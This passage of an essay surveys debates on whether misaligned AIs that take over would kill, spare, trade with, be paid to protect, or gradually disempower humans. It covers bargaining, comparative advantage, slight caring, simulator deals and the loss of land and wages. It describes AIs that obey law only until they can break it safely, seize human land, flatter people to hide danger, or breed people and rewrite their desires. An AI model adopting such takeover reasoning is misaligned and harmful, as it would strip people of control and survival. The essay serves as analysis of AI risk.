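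But the AIs' chance of failure would probably fall as they became richer, and it could fall faster than people's share of the wealth. In the bargaining model, when fighting itself does an AI no harm, people can keep a share no larger than the AI's chance of losing.

Barnett also expects AIs to value the rule of law out of self-interest. If they stole from humans, each AI would have to worry that it might be next. Similarly, he says, well-run countries don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, even though many people that age no longer work, partly because younger people would then fear for their own savings.

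An obvious reply is that younger people expect to be 80 one day, whereas AIs don't expect to become human. Barnett answers that AIs will themselves become obsolete as newer models overtake them, so they may see humans as the first of many generations that need the same protection. This would give an AI a reason to protect people only if it expected later AIs to treat humans and obsolete AIs alike, and later AIs might quite easily distinguish between outdated machines and animals.

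People have drawn such distinctions before. In an 1868 treaty, the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. After an army expedition found gold there, Congress took the land in 1877. White settlers didn't conclude that their own farms were unsafe, and American property law continued to protect those farms.

One of Barnett's critics thought that misaligned AIs would obey the law only while they were gathering power and trust, and would break it once they could do so safely. The same critic saw no reason for AIs to share the world with people if they could get rid of people and divide the world among themselves. Barnett doubts that AIs would form a single coalition against all humans, because AIs would also differ from one another. Another critic questioned whether AIs would get so rich, because a company could train a new AI to do the same work for less.

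Barnett and his critics disagree less about violence than it might appear. A third critic, who puts the chance of violent conflict in such a scenario at about 70%, sees no strong reason for AIs to go out of their way to kill humans who don't resist, though many might die if AIs fought each other over resources. Barnett is also very worried about that kind of war, but he thinks it would result from the collapse of the institutions that keep the peace, while his critics think it would result from AIs' goals.

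The Bezos comparison is persuasive when the weaker person has nothing the stronger one wants. If Amazon needed the worker's house for a warehouse, it would have to buy the house, and the worker could refuse or ask for a good price, because Amazon doesn't control the police. Barnett's argument therefore holds best when power is spread among many AIs and at least some of them want human property to stay safe.

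### Why people don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that an AI might trade with people, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) asks why we don't.

Ants could do many things that we would pay for. They could clean the inside of pipes, mend cracks, look for leaks behind walls or leave our kitchens. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so Grace guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire them. A human cleaner in the US costs about $35 an hour. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a million ants could carry off about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

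We can't take most of these services by force, because killing ants wouldn't get the pipes cleaned. Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, and an AI wouldn't have that problem with us. Even a very simple message, such as a warning that we would kill the ants unless they left the house, would save both sides trouble if the ants understood it.

Her readers gave examples of animals that we communicate with much better and still rarely trade with. People own dogs, breed them to be obedient and often kill those that bite. Beekeepers take honey and replace it with cheap syrup. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. Communication may be necessary for trade, but the stronger side also has to prefer trade to ownership.

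The AI has to trust the weaker side as well. Suppose a person's work is worth $100 a day to an AI, but there is a 1% chance each day that the person will sabotage a machine worth $20,000. The expected loss is $200 a day, so the AI shouldn't hire them even if they work for nothing. A superintelligence might be good at spotting saboteurs, but it would have to use resources to watch its workers.

Grace acknowledges that our position is worse than the ants' in one way, because ants can do some things that we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. She thinks this could happen long after AI becomes very powerful, and that people might still be useful for a number of niche tasks in the meantime.

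### Comparative advantage and a living wage

An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by trading with them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Both sides can gain when each does the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary, for example, still does better to operate and leave the typing to the secretary.

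Suppose an AI can make 1,000 machine parts or carry out 100 inspections in a day, while a person can make one part or carry out two inspections. The AI is better at both, but each inspection takes it as long as making ten parts. An inspection takes the person only as long as making half a part, so the person should do the inspections while the AI makes parts.

The person's earnings depend on the cost of running an AI for a day. Nobody will pay a person more for an inspection than an AI would charge, and competition among AIs should bring their prices down close to that cost.

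| Cost of running the AI for a day | Price of one inspection | Person's daily earnings from inspections | Person's daily earnings from making parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 | $100 | $5 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $20 | $1 |
| $50 | $0.50 | $1 | $0.05 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in every row. They earn 20 times as much by inspecting as by making parts, and an AI gains by hiring them for slightly less than it would cost to do the work itself. But if food and shelter cost $30 a day, the person can live on these wages only in the first row.

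Salib and Goldstein are hopeful because they think AI labour may become so valuable that AIs will hand less valuable tasks to people. This requires AI labour to remain scarce. If companies, or the AIs themselves, can cheaply build more computers and run more copies, the price of AI labour will fall and pull human wages down with it.

This is roughly what happened to horses. A horse in 1950 could pull a cart as well as a horse in 1890, and there was still some price at which it was worth hiring. But for most kinds of work, tractors and lorries had pushed that price below the cost of hay and a stable. The world now has about 40% fewer horses than it did in 1890, and Europe about 90% fewer.

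Many of the remaining horses are kept because people enjoy riding them. People might similarly keep jobs in which customers want a human, such as acting, sport or companionship. But if the customers are also human, they need money to pay for these services, and they can't all earn it by doing these jobs for each other.

The comparison with horses is too pessimistic in one respect, provided that AIs respect what people own. Horses owned nothing, but people own land, houses and shares in companies, and could live on rent and dividends after their wages had collapsed. They could even refuse to deal with AIs and go on farming and trading with one another as they do now. People without property could be in serious trouble, even if nobody broke a law.

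The argument from trade does not establish that proviso. Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people rather than ignore them, but the AI could also rob them. Soares makes this objection, arguing that an AI could use the matter and energy that now keep people alive to replace them with better trading partners.

The cropland that feeds an average person covers about a fifth of a hectare. Solar panels that are 20% efficient would generate about 74 kilowatts on average on that land, enough to run about 3,700 AIs if each were as efficient as a human brain. Chips might never be that efficient, and an AI could build in the desert first. But once it had used up the empty land, a person's work would have to be worth more than that of thousands of AIs for the AI to gain more from feeding that person than from covering the cropland with solar panels.

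Until then, people would be safer if they could still fight back or if other AIs would defend their property, because taking their land would then put the AI at risk or use up its resources. Under the bargaining model, an AI that nobody could threaten would leave people a share close to zero, and trade would give it no reason to add to that share, so they would keep their land only if the AI wanted them to.

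## How little would an AI have to care for people to survive?

An AI that nobody could threaten might still let people keep their land if it cared about them slightly. How much it would have to care depends on what it would lose by sparing them.

### The price of sparing humanity

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from expanding slightly faster, since the AI wouldn't have to keep the Earth livable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, makes a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

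A rough calculation supports him. Because space is expanding, a probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of the reachable universe that an AI would lose in a year is about

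3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 5.5 billion. The last column of the table assumes that the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 billion |
| One month | 1 in 66 billion | 30 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 360 billion |

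Christiano's range therefore covers delays from about two days to five and a half years. He adds that people who share Soares's view of how fast AI will develop should expect a delay of hours or days, which would mean the AI gives up even less by sparing humanity.

The AI would also have to leave the Earth some sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky puts this at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. To check the figure, compare the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun with a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. The Earth's radius R is 6.37 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is 149.6 billion metres, so the share is

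πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. But that is a share of one star. A month's delay would cost the AI 30 billion stars, so over the long run the delay is almost the whole price.

An AI could also keep people alive without preserving the Earth as it is. Yudkowsky points out that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt imagines an AI that boils the oceans but keeps people in a shelter, or that scans their brains and runs them as digital minds. He thinks running the digital minds might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less.

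### Why a faint preference could decide the matter

An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive would easily spare them if that meant waiting a month, because a billionth is about 66 times what it would lose by the delay. An AI willing to give up the same amount to get rid of people would kill them even if they weren't in its way. This is why Christiano says the crux of his disagreement with Soares is whether an AI would care even slightly about people.

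Christiano gives several reasons to expect an AI to care slightly about people. Humans willingly spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things like protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He suspects that most minds have similarly messy preferences, and he knows of no intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

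He developed this in another exchange with Soares. Humans are the only intelligent species we can examine, and he thinks we would collectively give much more than a millionth of our resources to protecting creatures too weak to do anything for us. One example is weak evidence, but he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. Such a small amount of kindness would hardly affect how well a system performs, so training would create little pressure to remove it. Developers also train today's systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to behave well towards them.

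The objection Christiano found most persuasive is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors weren't clever enough to work out exactly when kindness helped them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He replies that this would remove kindness only if being kind were a disadvantage in training. He accepts that kindness would eventually disappear if an AI met enough cases where it was a disadvantage, as might happen if a company trained the AI to ruin competitors or an army trained it to fight.

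### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky wrote his essay about sunlight in reply to people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If Arnault has $170 billion, the same fraction of his fortune is about $77. He could easily afford to give you $77, but he won't do it just because you ask.

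Yudkowsky says his point is narrow, and he isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted one, but being rich doesn't make him want it. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could afford only about two billion of them. There are far more things than that to buy, so he probably still wouldn't buy the biscuit.

The comparison with Arnault defeats the argument from the size of the solar system, but it doesn't show that an AI would lack the wish to spare people. Christiano argues that it might well have that wish. He could also answer that humanity differs from a stranger asking Arnault for money, because Arnault may get thousands of such requests, whereas only one civilisation would have built the AI.

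In the essay, Yudkowsky also answers people who hope that an AI would be too easygoing to want all the sunlight. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working assistant to save itself trouble. And if training left an AI with a hundred jumbled desires, he thinks at least one would probably be a desire that a little more energy could always help satisfy.

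Christiano also starts from an AI with jumbled desires, but expects at least one of them to be kind. Both views could be true of the same AI. It would want all the sunlight for one purpose and also want to leave some for people, so their fate would depend on how it weighed those desires.

### Caring in the right way

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that would last as it became more capable and reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time in training may do so for reasons that no longer apply once it can do whatever it likes, so its behavior doesn't show that it is 95% good and will give people a generous share of the future.

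Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish between an AI that has all our values but gives them little weight and one that has only some of them. An AI with a faint but complete concern for people might look after them once it had satisfied its stronger desires. But an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, since developers skilled enough to get so close could presumably fix the last mistake. They use the example to show how badly things could go if one important value were missing.

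If an AI did come to want "free people getting what they want", it could grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it could count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. The supplement presents these as illustrations, not predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI will most likely never acquire such a wish.

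These examples show that caring about people doesn't guarantee them a good future. They are weaker evidence that everyone would die. People stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive, and so would people whose wishes the AI granted carefully. Humanity survives in more possible futures than it flourishes in, so an AI could fail to bring about a flourishing humanity and still let people live.

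Soares also worries that an AI might preserve something other than us. In the discussion under his post, he says it is moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he wouldn't count it as survival if the AI replaced people with an improved imitation. He compares this to how people who want to preserve nature might, if they could, also get rid of parasites that eat animals alive and change much else to suit their own tastes. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity could similarly want to change people.

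*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of the supplement, takes the idea to an extreme in a parable. An AI burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows of vaguely human figures performing strange dances. The dances satisfy some desire the AI picked up in training. In a sense it does like something about humans, but this doesn't help any actual human.

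Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. If you tried to help some creatures and they hated what you were proposing, you would normally try something else. You wouldn't need a complete theory of their interests to notice that they didn't want to die. Soares answered that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. A teenager with the power to make any decision permanent could ruin their life without anyone forcing them.

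That answer applies to an AI that helps too eagerly, but not to one that merely leaves people alone, since a person can refrain from shooting an animal without understanding its deepest wishes. By the end of the exchange, Soares had become somewhat more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them to suit its preferences instead of killing them.

### Peaches and apples

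Even an AI that sincerely preferred people to live might let them die if it valued other uses of its resources more. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to buying fruit. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and they cost the same, you would buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of your fruit budget on apples, unless you also wanted some variety.

The difference is easy to see in a formula. Let x be what an AI spends on its main goal and y what it spends on people. If it tries to make

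100x + y

as large as possible, each unit of resources does a hundred times more good, by its standards, when spent on the main goal. It therefore spends nothing on people, however rich it becomes. But if it tries to maximise

100 ln x + ln y,

where ln is the natural logarithm, each extra unit matters less the more it has already spent on the same thing. The best plan is then to spend one part in 101 on people, and this share stays the same when the AI gets richer.

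Whether an AI spares humanity can depend on whether it gives human survival a fixed value or sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people. An AI of the first kind might value human survival exactly as much as one extra star for its main goal. If it could never leave the solar system, it would spare people, because doing so would lose it less than a billionth of a star. If the same AI could reach 20 billion galaxies, it would let people die, because waiting a month to save them would lose it 30 billion stars. An AI of the second kind that could reach as many galaxies and set aside a billionth of its resources would have two trillion stars for people, far more than the 30 billion it would lose by waiting.

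The commenter objects that Greenblatt goes from an AI caring slightly about people to it giving them a slight share of its resources, without explaining why it would think in shares. A billionth of the universe is still an enormous amount of whatever else the AI wants. Another reader did a similar calculation for computing power. If matter can perform 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram, and one person needs about eight tonnes of material to live in minimal comfort, then keeping that person alive for a second forgoes about 10³⁹ operations. The reader estimates that all existing computers would need roughly three billion years to perform that many.

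Greenblatt answers that he isn't assuming an AI wants variety or values each additional galaxy less than the last. By slight caring, he means caring enough to actually give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He would call the attitude to apples a slight preference, and he agrees that an AI might have a slight preference for human survival and still choose the galaxies. He also agrees that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to treat existing humans as special.

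But people often care about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. Greenblatt thinks that even someone fairly committed to maximising total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for an additional galaxy, or kill aliens for their property when sparing them would mean giving up so little. A reader of Soares's post similarly suggests that an AI might acquire a general respect for other beings' boundaries. It would never bother to create humans, but it would avoid intruding on those who already existed, just as someone who never buys apples may still refuse to cut down a neighbour's apple tree.

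The commenter who had raised the example wasn't persuaded. They thought that caring in shares describes humans fairly well, because a person's desires compete like parties in a parliament, but that it is a bad fit for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Another critic argued that caring about a billionth of one's wealth, however much that is, is a human failure to grasp large numbers, and that a superintelligence with this failing would do badly at many other tasks.

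That criticism seems too strong. An AI using the logarithmic formula could be good at arithmetic and know exactly how many stars it was giving up. It would just have different goals from an AI using the other formula. So competence doesn't rule out Greenblatt's kind of caring, though this is no reason to expect it. Whether training produces it is an empirical question.

There are also ways for an AI to care in shares and still let people die:

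- It might care about too many things. If people were one of 100 billion equally small concerns, each would get a hundred-billionth of its resources, which isn't enough to pay for a month's delay.
- It might be impatient. Greenblatt notes that a month could matter much more to an AI that wanted results now, although such an AI would also have less reason to plan a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal.
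- It might never get round to it. People and organisations often neglect things that they would quite like to do and could easily afford.
- It might have an equally faint wish to do something else with the Earth, such as maximising economic growth there. Greenblatt replies that it could do that and keep people alive elsewhere.

The first commenter also described how an AI's caring might show up in a quick answer but vanish in a long plan. Suppose a system picks its options partly at random and chooses to save the Earth one time in a thousand. If saving the Earth took five steps, and the system could change its mind before each one, it would finish the plan only once in 10¹⁵ attempts. So we couldn't infer much from an AI that said, when asked, that it would rather people lived.

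### Is ruthlessness the default?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) wouldn't have even this faint kindness unless somebody discovered how to build it in. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he starts from the fact that an AI able to found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. He sees only two realistic explanations for how it finds the few actions that work.

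One is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that will bring them about. He says anyone who has worked with such systems knows they will exploit any available means unless their programmers take special care. If you tell one that it's good for a person to be happy, it may decide to drug the person, and if you tell it that lying is bad, it may learn that getting caught is bad. Humans also pursue goals, but evolution gave us social instincts that restrain us, and he says nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent.

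The other explanation is imitation, where an AI does something clever because it has learned to predict what a clever human would do. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability this way, so he doesn't expect them to be ruthless by default. But he argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans have already worked out. He expects developers either to modify language models until they rely on consequentialism or to replace them with a different kind of AI that does, and he expects ruthlessness in both cases.

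One commenter replied that developers use much more reinforcement learning than they used to, so Byrnes should be less sure where language models get their abilities. A system that began by imitating people might also keep roughly human goals as it got better at pursuing them. Humans invented writing and science by pursuing goals, and most of them weren't sociopaths, so an AI that learned to imitate how people make discoveries might also acquire their restraint.

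Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. He asked whether they would develop new sciences, as humanity has. To do so, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Their errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept whatever worked, they would be relying on consequentialism, and the influence of the original human writing would fade over the centuries.

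The commenter agreed that the test was interesting but thought Byrnes had shown only that current models imitate human learning badly. Human inventors also keep the ideas that work, without losing their social instincts. The commenter still expected developers to make ruthless systems by accident unless they were very lucky or knew exactly what they were doing.

Byrnes gives a good reason to doubt that kindness will survive automatically when an AI learns mainly from results. His argument would also favour the commenter over Greenblatt in the dispute about shares, since a system that searches for the highest score has no reason to set aside even a billionth of its resources for anything that doesn't raise that score. But a ruthless AI may still take an interest in people. An AI determined to make a person happy by any means needs that person alive, and the human in Byrnes's example is drugged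 because the AI takes too much interest in them.

### Could someone else pay?

A ruthless AI might still spare humanity if someone offered it something in return. Greenblatt thinks this is another possible source of the small motivation an AI would need to spare people, and Christiano also takes it seriously. Both have distant trading partners in mind.

The simplest buyers would be aliens. An AI spreading through space might eventually meet a civilisation that cared about the species the AI had displaced and would trade for living humans or recordings of their brains. The AI would need to anticipate this trade before it killed everyone, since it might not meet any aliens for millions of years.

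Simulators might be able to reward kindness much sooner. If humans elsewhere, or some other species, built a safe superintelligence, they could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their creators, then give real resources to those that behaved kindly. An AI that had just taken over the Earth couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations. If it put the chance at one in a million, and expected a reward worth a ten-thousandth of the reachable universe, sparing people would gain it 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe on average. That is more than six times what it would lose from a month's delay.

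The third proposal involves distant cooperators who never contact the AI. Under evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose elsewhere. If it spares a weak species that others care about, it can expect agents who reason the same way to protect things it cares about. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a great deal to any evolved civilisation. The proposal works only on an AI that accepts this reasoning.

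Soares said he finds ECL confused whenever he looks at it closely, though he hadn't yet written out his objections. He would give the same warning even if an AI sold recordings of our brains to aliens, because he would still call that death. He thinks most people who ask why an AI would kill us want to know why it wouldn't leave us alone or care about us, not whether someone in another galaxy might buy us back.

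Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds the case for payment stronger than the case for kindness, but also somewhat circular. Humans can offer to pay only if they have some chance of eventually controlling a large part of the universe, so the less likely we are to solve alignment, the less we can offer. Greenblatt answers that aliens could pay instead, and that some more competent than us may exist even if alignment turns out to be very hard.

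Another participant raised a problem familiar from Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God in case he exists. Just as different gods might reward different beliefs, different buyers might want different things from an AI. Some might pay for free people living on a healthy planet, while others might prefer an untouched copy of humanity in storage, which the AI could offer to the widest range of customers. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people considered nearly as bad as death. In a later comment, he was more hopeful about payment than about kindness. He gave payment about a 75% chance of being enough, provided that AIs care about such deals and nobody pays more for a different outcome.

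All of these proposals rely on guesses about beings nobody has observed. Because the sums are so small, a modest offer might save humanity, but a slightly better offer for something else could doom it. One commenter under Soares's post compared relying on helpful aliens to a desperate last throw in a football game. Another thought payment was quite likely to keep people alive but still called it "totally insane" to depend on it.

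## Can people die or lose everything without violence?

People could lose their land, their income and eventually their lives even if an AI never attacked anyone, whether it spared them out of kindness or because someone paid it to. From the 1760s, Parliament passed thousands of acts that let English landowners fence off fields where villagers had grazed their animals. The landowners rarely needed soldiers, and the country grew richer over the following century, but many villagers lost part of their living.

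### How institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI trying to take power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

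In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying a cup of coffee, and the customer buys it with money earned in a similar way. If AIs do all this work for less, the customer may have nothing to spend. A company that prefers human workers and managers will lose business to companies that don't, so even a well-meaning company may not keep employing people.

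A government needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would lose much less by ignoring the public.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably despite having little say in how they are governed.

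Culture has had a similar safeguard. A community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the ideology declined with it. If AIs wrote and spread most ideas, an ideology could keep spreading even as the people living under it died.

Kulveit and colleagues think a failing economy could damage a healthy government as easily as the government could correct the economy, and the same holds in reverse, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying for more of it. In what they call relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, which could plausibly end in extinction.

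The AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He thinks the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. But he includes armed conflict among the possible causes, so his estimate isn't for peaceful displacement alone.

### From wages to farmland

In one online debate, someone asked about a scenario in which AIs buy farmland and use it for something else. The AIs break no laws, but over months or years large numbers of people become unable to provide for themselves.

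Suppose a van driver owns no land or shares, and her food comes from a fifth of a hectare of cropland. The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | Her yearly wages | Rent on the land that feeds her | Rest of her food bill | Total food bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | $40,000 | $80 | $2,920 | $3,000 |
| AI helps drivers | $60,000 | $80 | $1,920 | $2,000 |
| AI replaces drivers | $2,000 | $80 | $920 | $1,000 |
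| AIs bid for farmland | $2,000 | $6,500 | $920 | $7,420 |

At first AI makes her work more productive and her wages rise. Kulveit and colleagues also illustrate a future in which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete. Matthew Barnett, who expects AIs to get rich within the law, puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In the example, the driver can still afford to eat after her wages collapse, because automation has also made farming cheaper. (She would probably lose her home first.)

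Then a company run by AIs wants the field for solar panels. Panels on her fifth of a hectare would generate about 650,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If each kilowatt-hour sells for a cent more than it costs to produce, the company can afford $6,500 a year in rent. The landowner rents the field to the company, and the driver can no longer buy enough food, even though nobody has taken anything that belonged to her.

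This last stage might come late or never, because landowners couldn't charge high rents while AIs had plenty of empty land to build on. Once empty land ran short, though, even people who had become much richer might be priced out. Someone whose income had risen tenfold could buy ten times as many machine-made goods, but AIs whose income had risen a thousandfold could outbid them for anything in fixed supply, including land, and relative disempowerment could become absolute.

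High prices have killed people before. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although the economist Amartya Sen calculated that the food supply was only about 5% below its average for the previous five years. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice much faster than farm labourers' wages. Other historians think the shortage was worse than Sen allowed, but few doubt that the people who went hungry were those who could not afford food.

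### Would ownership, taxes and law protect people?

The driver would have been much safer if she had owned the field. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital, such as land and companies. If AIs do earn wages, competition may keep them very low, or governments can tax them at more than 50%. A reader in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI-run companies to give most of their surplus to shareholders, much as companies do now.

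In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) replies that Europe's aristocrats were in the same position before the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet over one or two centuries they lost their dominance to industrialists. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners weren't good at judging. They couldn't easily have invested in everything, because much of the growth was in new firms that needed little outside money.

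AIs could also acquire capital of their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities for AI agents, called A-corps, and accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources. Beren points out that even if newcomers take only 1% of the wealth in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after about 69 rounds. If newcomers take half, which Beren thinks is closer to what happens in practice, the original owners have less than a thousandth of the wealth after ten rounds.

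But many aristocrats stayed rich, and Beren expects people to live much better during the transition even as their share of the economy approaches zero. Suppose people start out owning the whole economy, which grows by 25% a year while their share shrinks by a tenth each year. After 20 years they would own 12% of an economy 87 times as large, making them about ten times richer. If enough of that wealth were farmland that they refused to sell, they could also keep feeding themselves.

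Not everyone would be so lucky, because ownership is very unequal. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so capital tends to become more concentrated. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that a small elite might end up with nearly all the power. It considers this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, about ten times as likely as well-aligned AIs leaving everyone powerless. This is a good argument that some humans would keep control, but it wouldn't reassure people who own little.

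Redistribution could help her, and a fast-growing economy could easily afford it. Giving eight billion people $7,420 each would cost about $59 trillion a year, roughly half of what the world now produces. After 20 years of 25% annual growth, the same payments would cost about 0.6% of world output.

Governments might not choose to pay, however. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people living on state payments would depend on a government that no longer needed them. *Position* therefore recommends that governments pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Governments could also reserve farmland for growing food, and several countries already restrict who may buy farmland. But someone would have to enforce these laws for as long as people needed them, against the wishes of companies that might be richer than the state.

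Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. People's expectations can change what happens, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Voters who expected AIs' purchases to make food unaffordable might ban those purchases years in advance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that slow changes would give people time to respond, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them.

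I find this persuasive as long as people act early. A strike works only while somebody needs the strikers, so the best time to resist would be while wages were still rising, when few people would see a reason to. People might also prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, as happens in the critical response's own scenario. If people did fight back, the change might not stay peaceful. Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios underestimate the possibility of major social conflict.

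### A kind start might not last

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes that many of these protections work at first: AIs are fairly kind, people can control the early ones, defences stop any single system from breaking away, and the Earth is a protected zone with something like property rights. Even so, its author expects most biological humans to die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later.

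The argument relies on natural selection. Digital minds can easily copy and modify themselves, and at least some will want to spread as far as they can. Their descendants will inherit that ambition and acquire more resources than less ambitious AIs. When the solar system has no unclaimed resources left, they will want what others have, and no single authority will be strong enough to stop them. AIs might also think so fast that they go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change in one year, so the first generation's kindness could disappear quickly.

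The author describes playing *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded engineer builds factories on a planet with native creatures. The author didn't want to harm the creatures and spent a long time looking for oil away from their colonies. As the factories grew, one troublesome camp began to seem small and very easy to remove. The author never removed it, so the story is better evidence of temptation than of what a fairly kind AI would do.

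The author calls the conclusion a moderately confident guess about what would follow from the hopeful assumptions, with a lot of uncertainty about the reasoning. The author considers those assumptions very unrealistic and also thinks 80 years is far too long.

One commenter replied that if an AI could defend a region of space against any attacker, people living there would lose the rest of the universe but survive. Clever AIs might also see the danger and agree to stop it. The author accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem if they made it while AIs that cared about people were still dominant. Selection also needs variation, which a digital mind can prevent by checking that its copy is identical. That would help AIs that wanted to stay kind, but it wouldn't stop others from changing themselves on purpose.

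Humanity would die out slowly even if every woman had only one child. Each generation would be half the size of the last, so eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to dwindle to one. For humanity to disappear within 80 years, births would have to stop almost completely, or people would have to die early or become something other than human.

### Alive but not free

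People might survive as something like pets. One commenter on the essay points out that nobody asks the family dog whether it wants to be neutered, or whether the family should move to a flat that forbids pets. The commenter thinks this is the best humans can hope for from AIs that outclass them, but doesn't consider it a success. Kulveit and colleagues more bleakly compare people to cattle in an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system that feeds them.

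Some people who expect gentler outcomes are less troubled by domestication. They say it would be odd to call it a catastrophe for Bengal cats that they no longer have to hunt for food. That is reasonable if only the cats' comfort matters. But humans make plans, and even a captive who lacked nothing would know that the keeper could cancel those plans. Good care would also last only as long as the keeper wanted to provide it.

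An AI that kept people could also change them over many generations. Breeders turned wolves into pugs by choosing which animals had puppies, and many pugs struggle to breathe. The AI could similarly breed people to be easy to look after. Their descendants would survive but might have little in common with us.

An AI could also alter people's desires directly. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people who can't afford some necessities but have drugs that make it easy to feel good and plenty of engaging virtual worlds. An AI that wanted people to be content might find it easier to change their desires than to satisfy the ones they already had. They would then say they were happy, so their answers wouldn't show whether the AI had treated them well.

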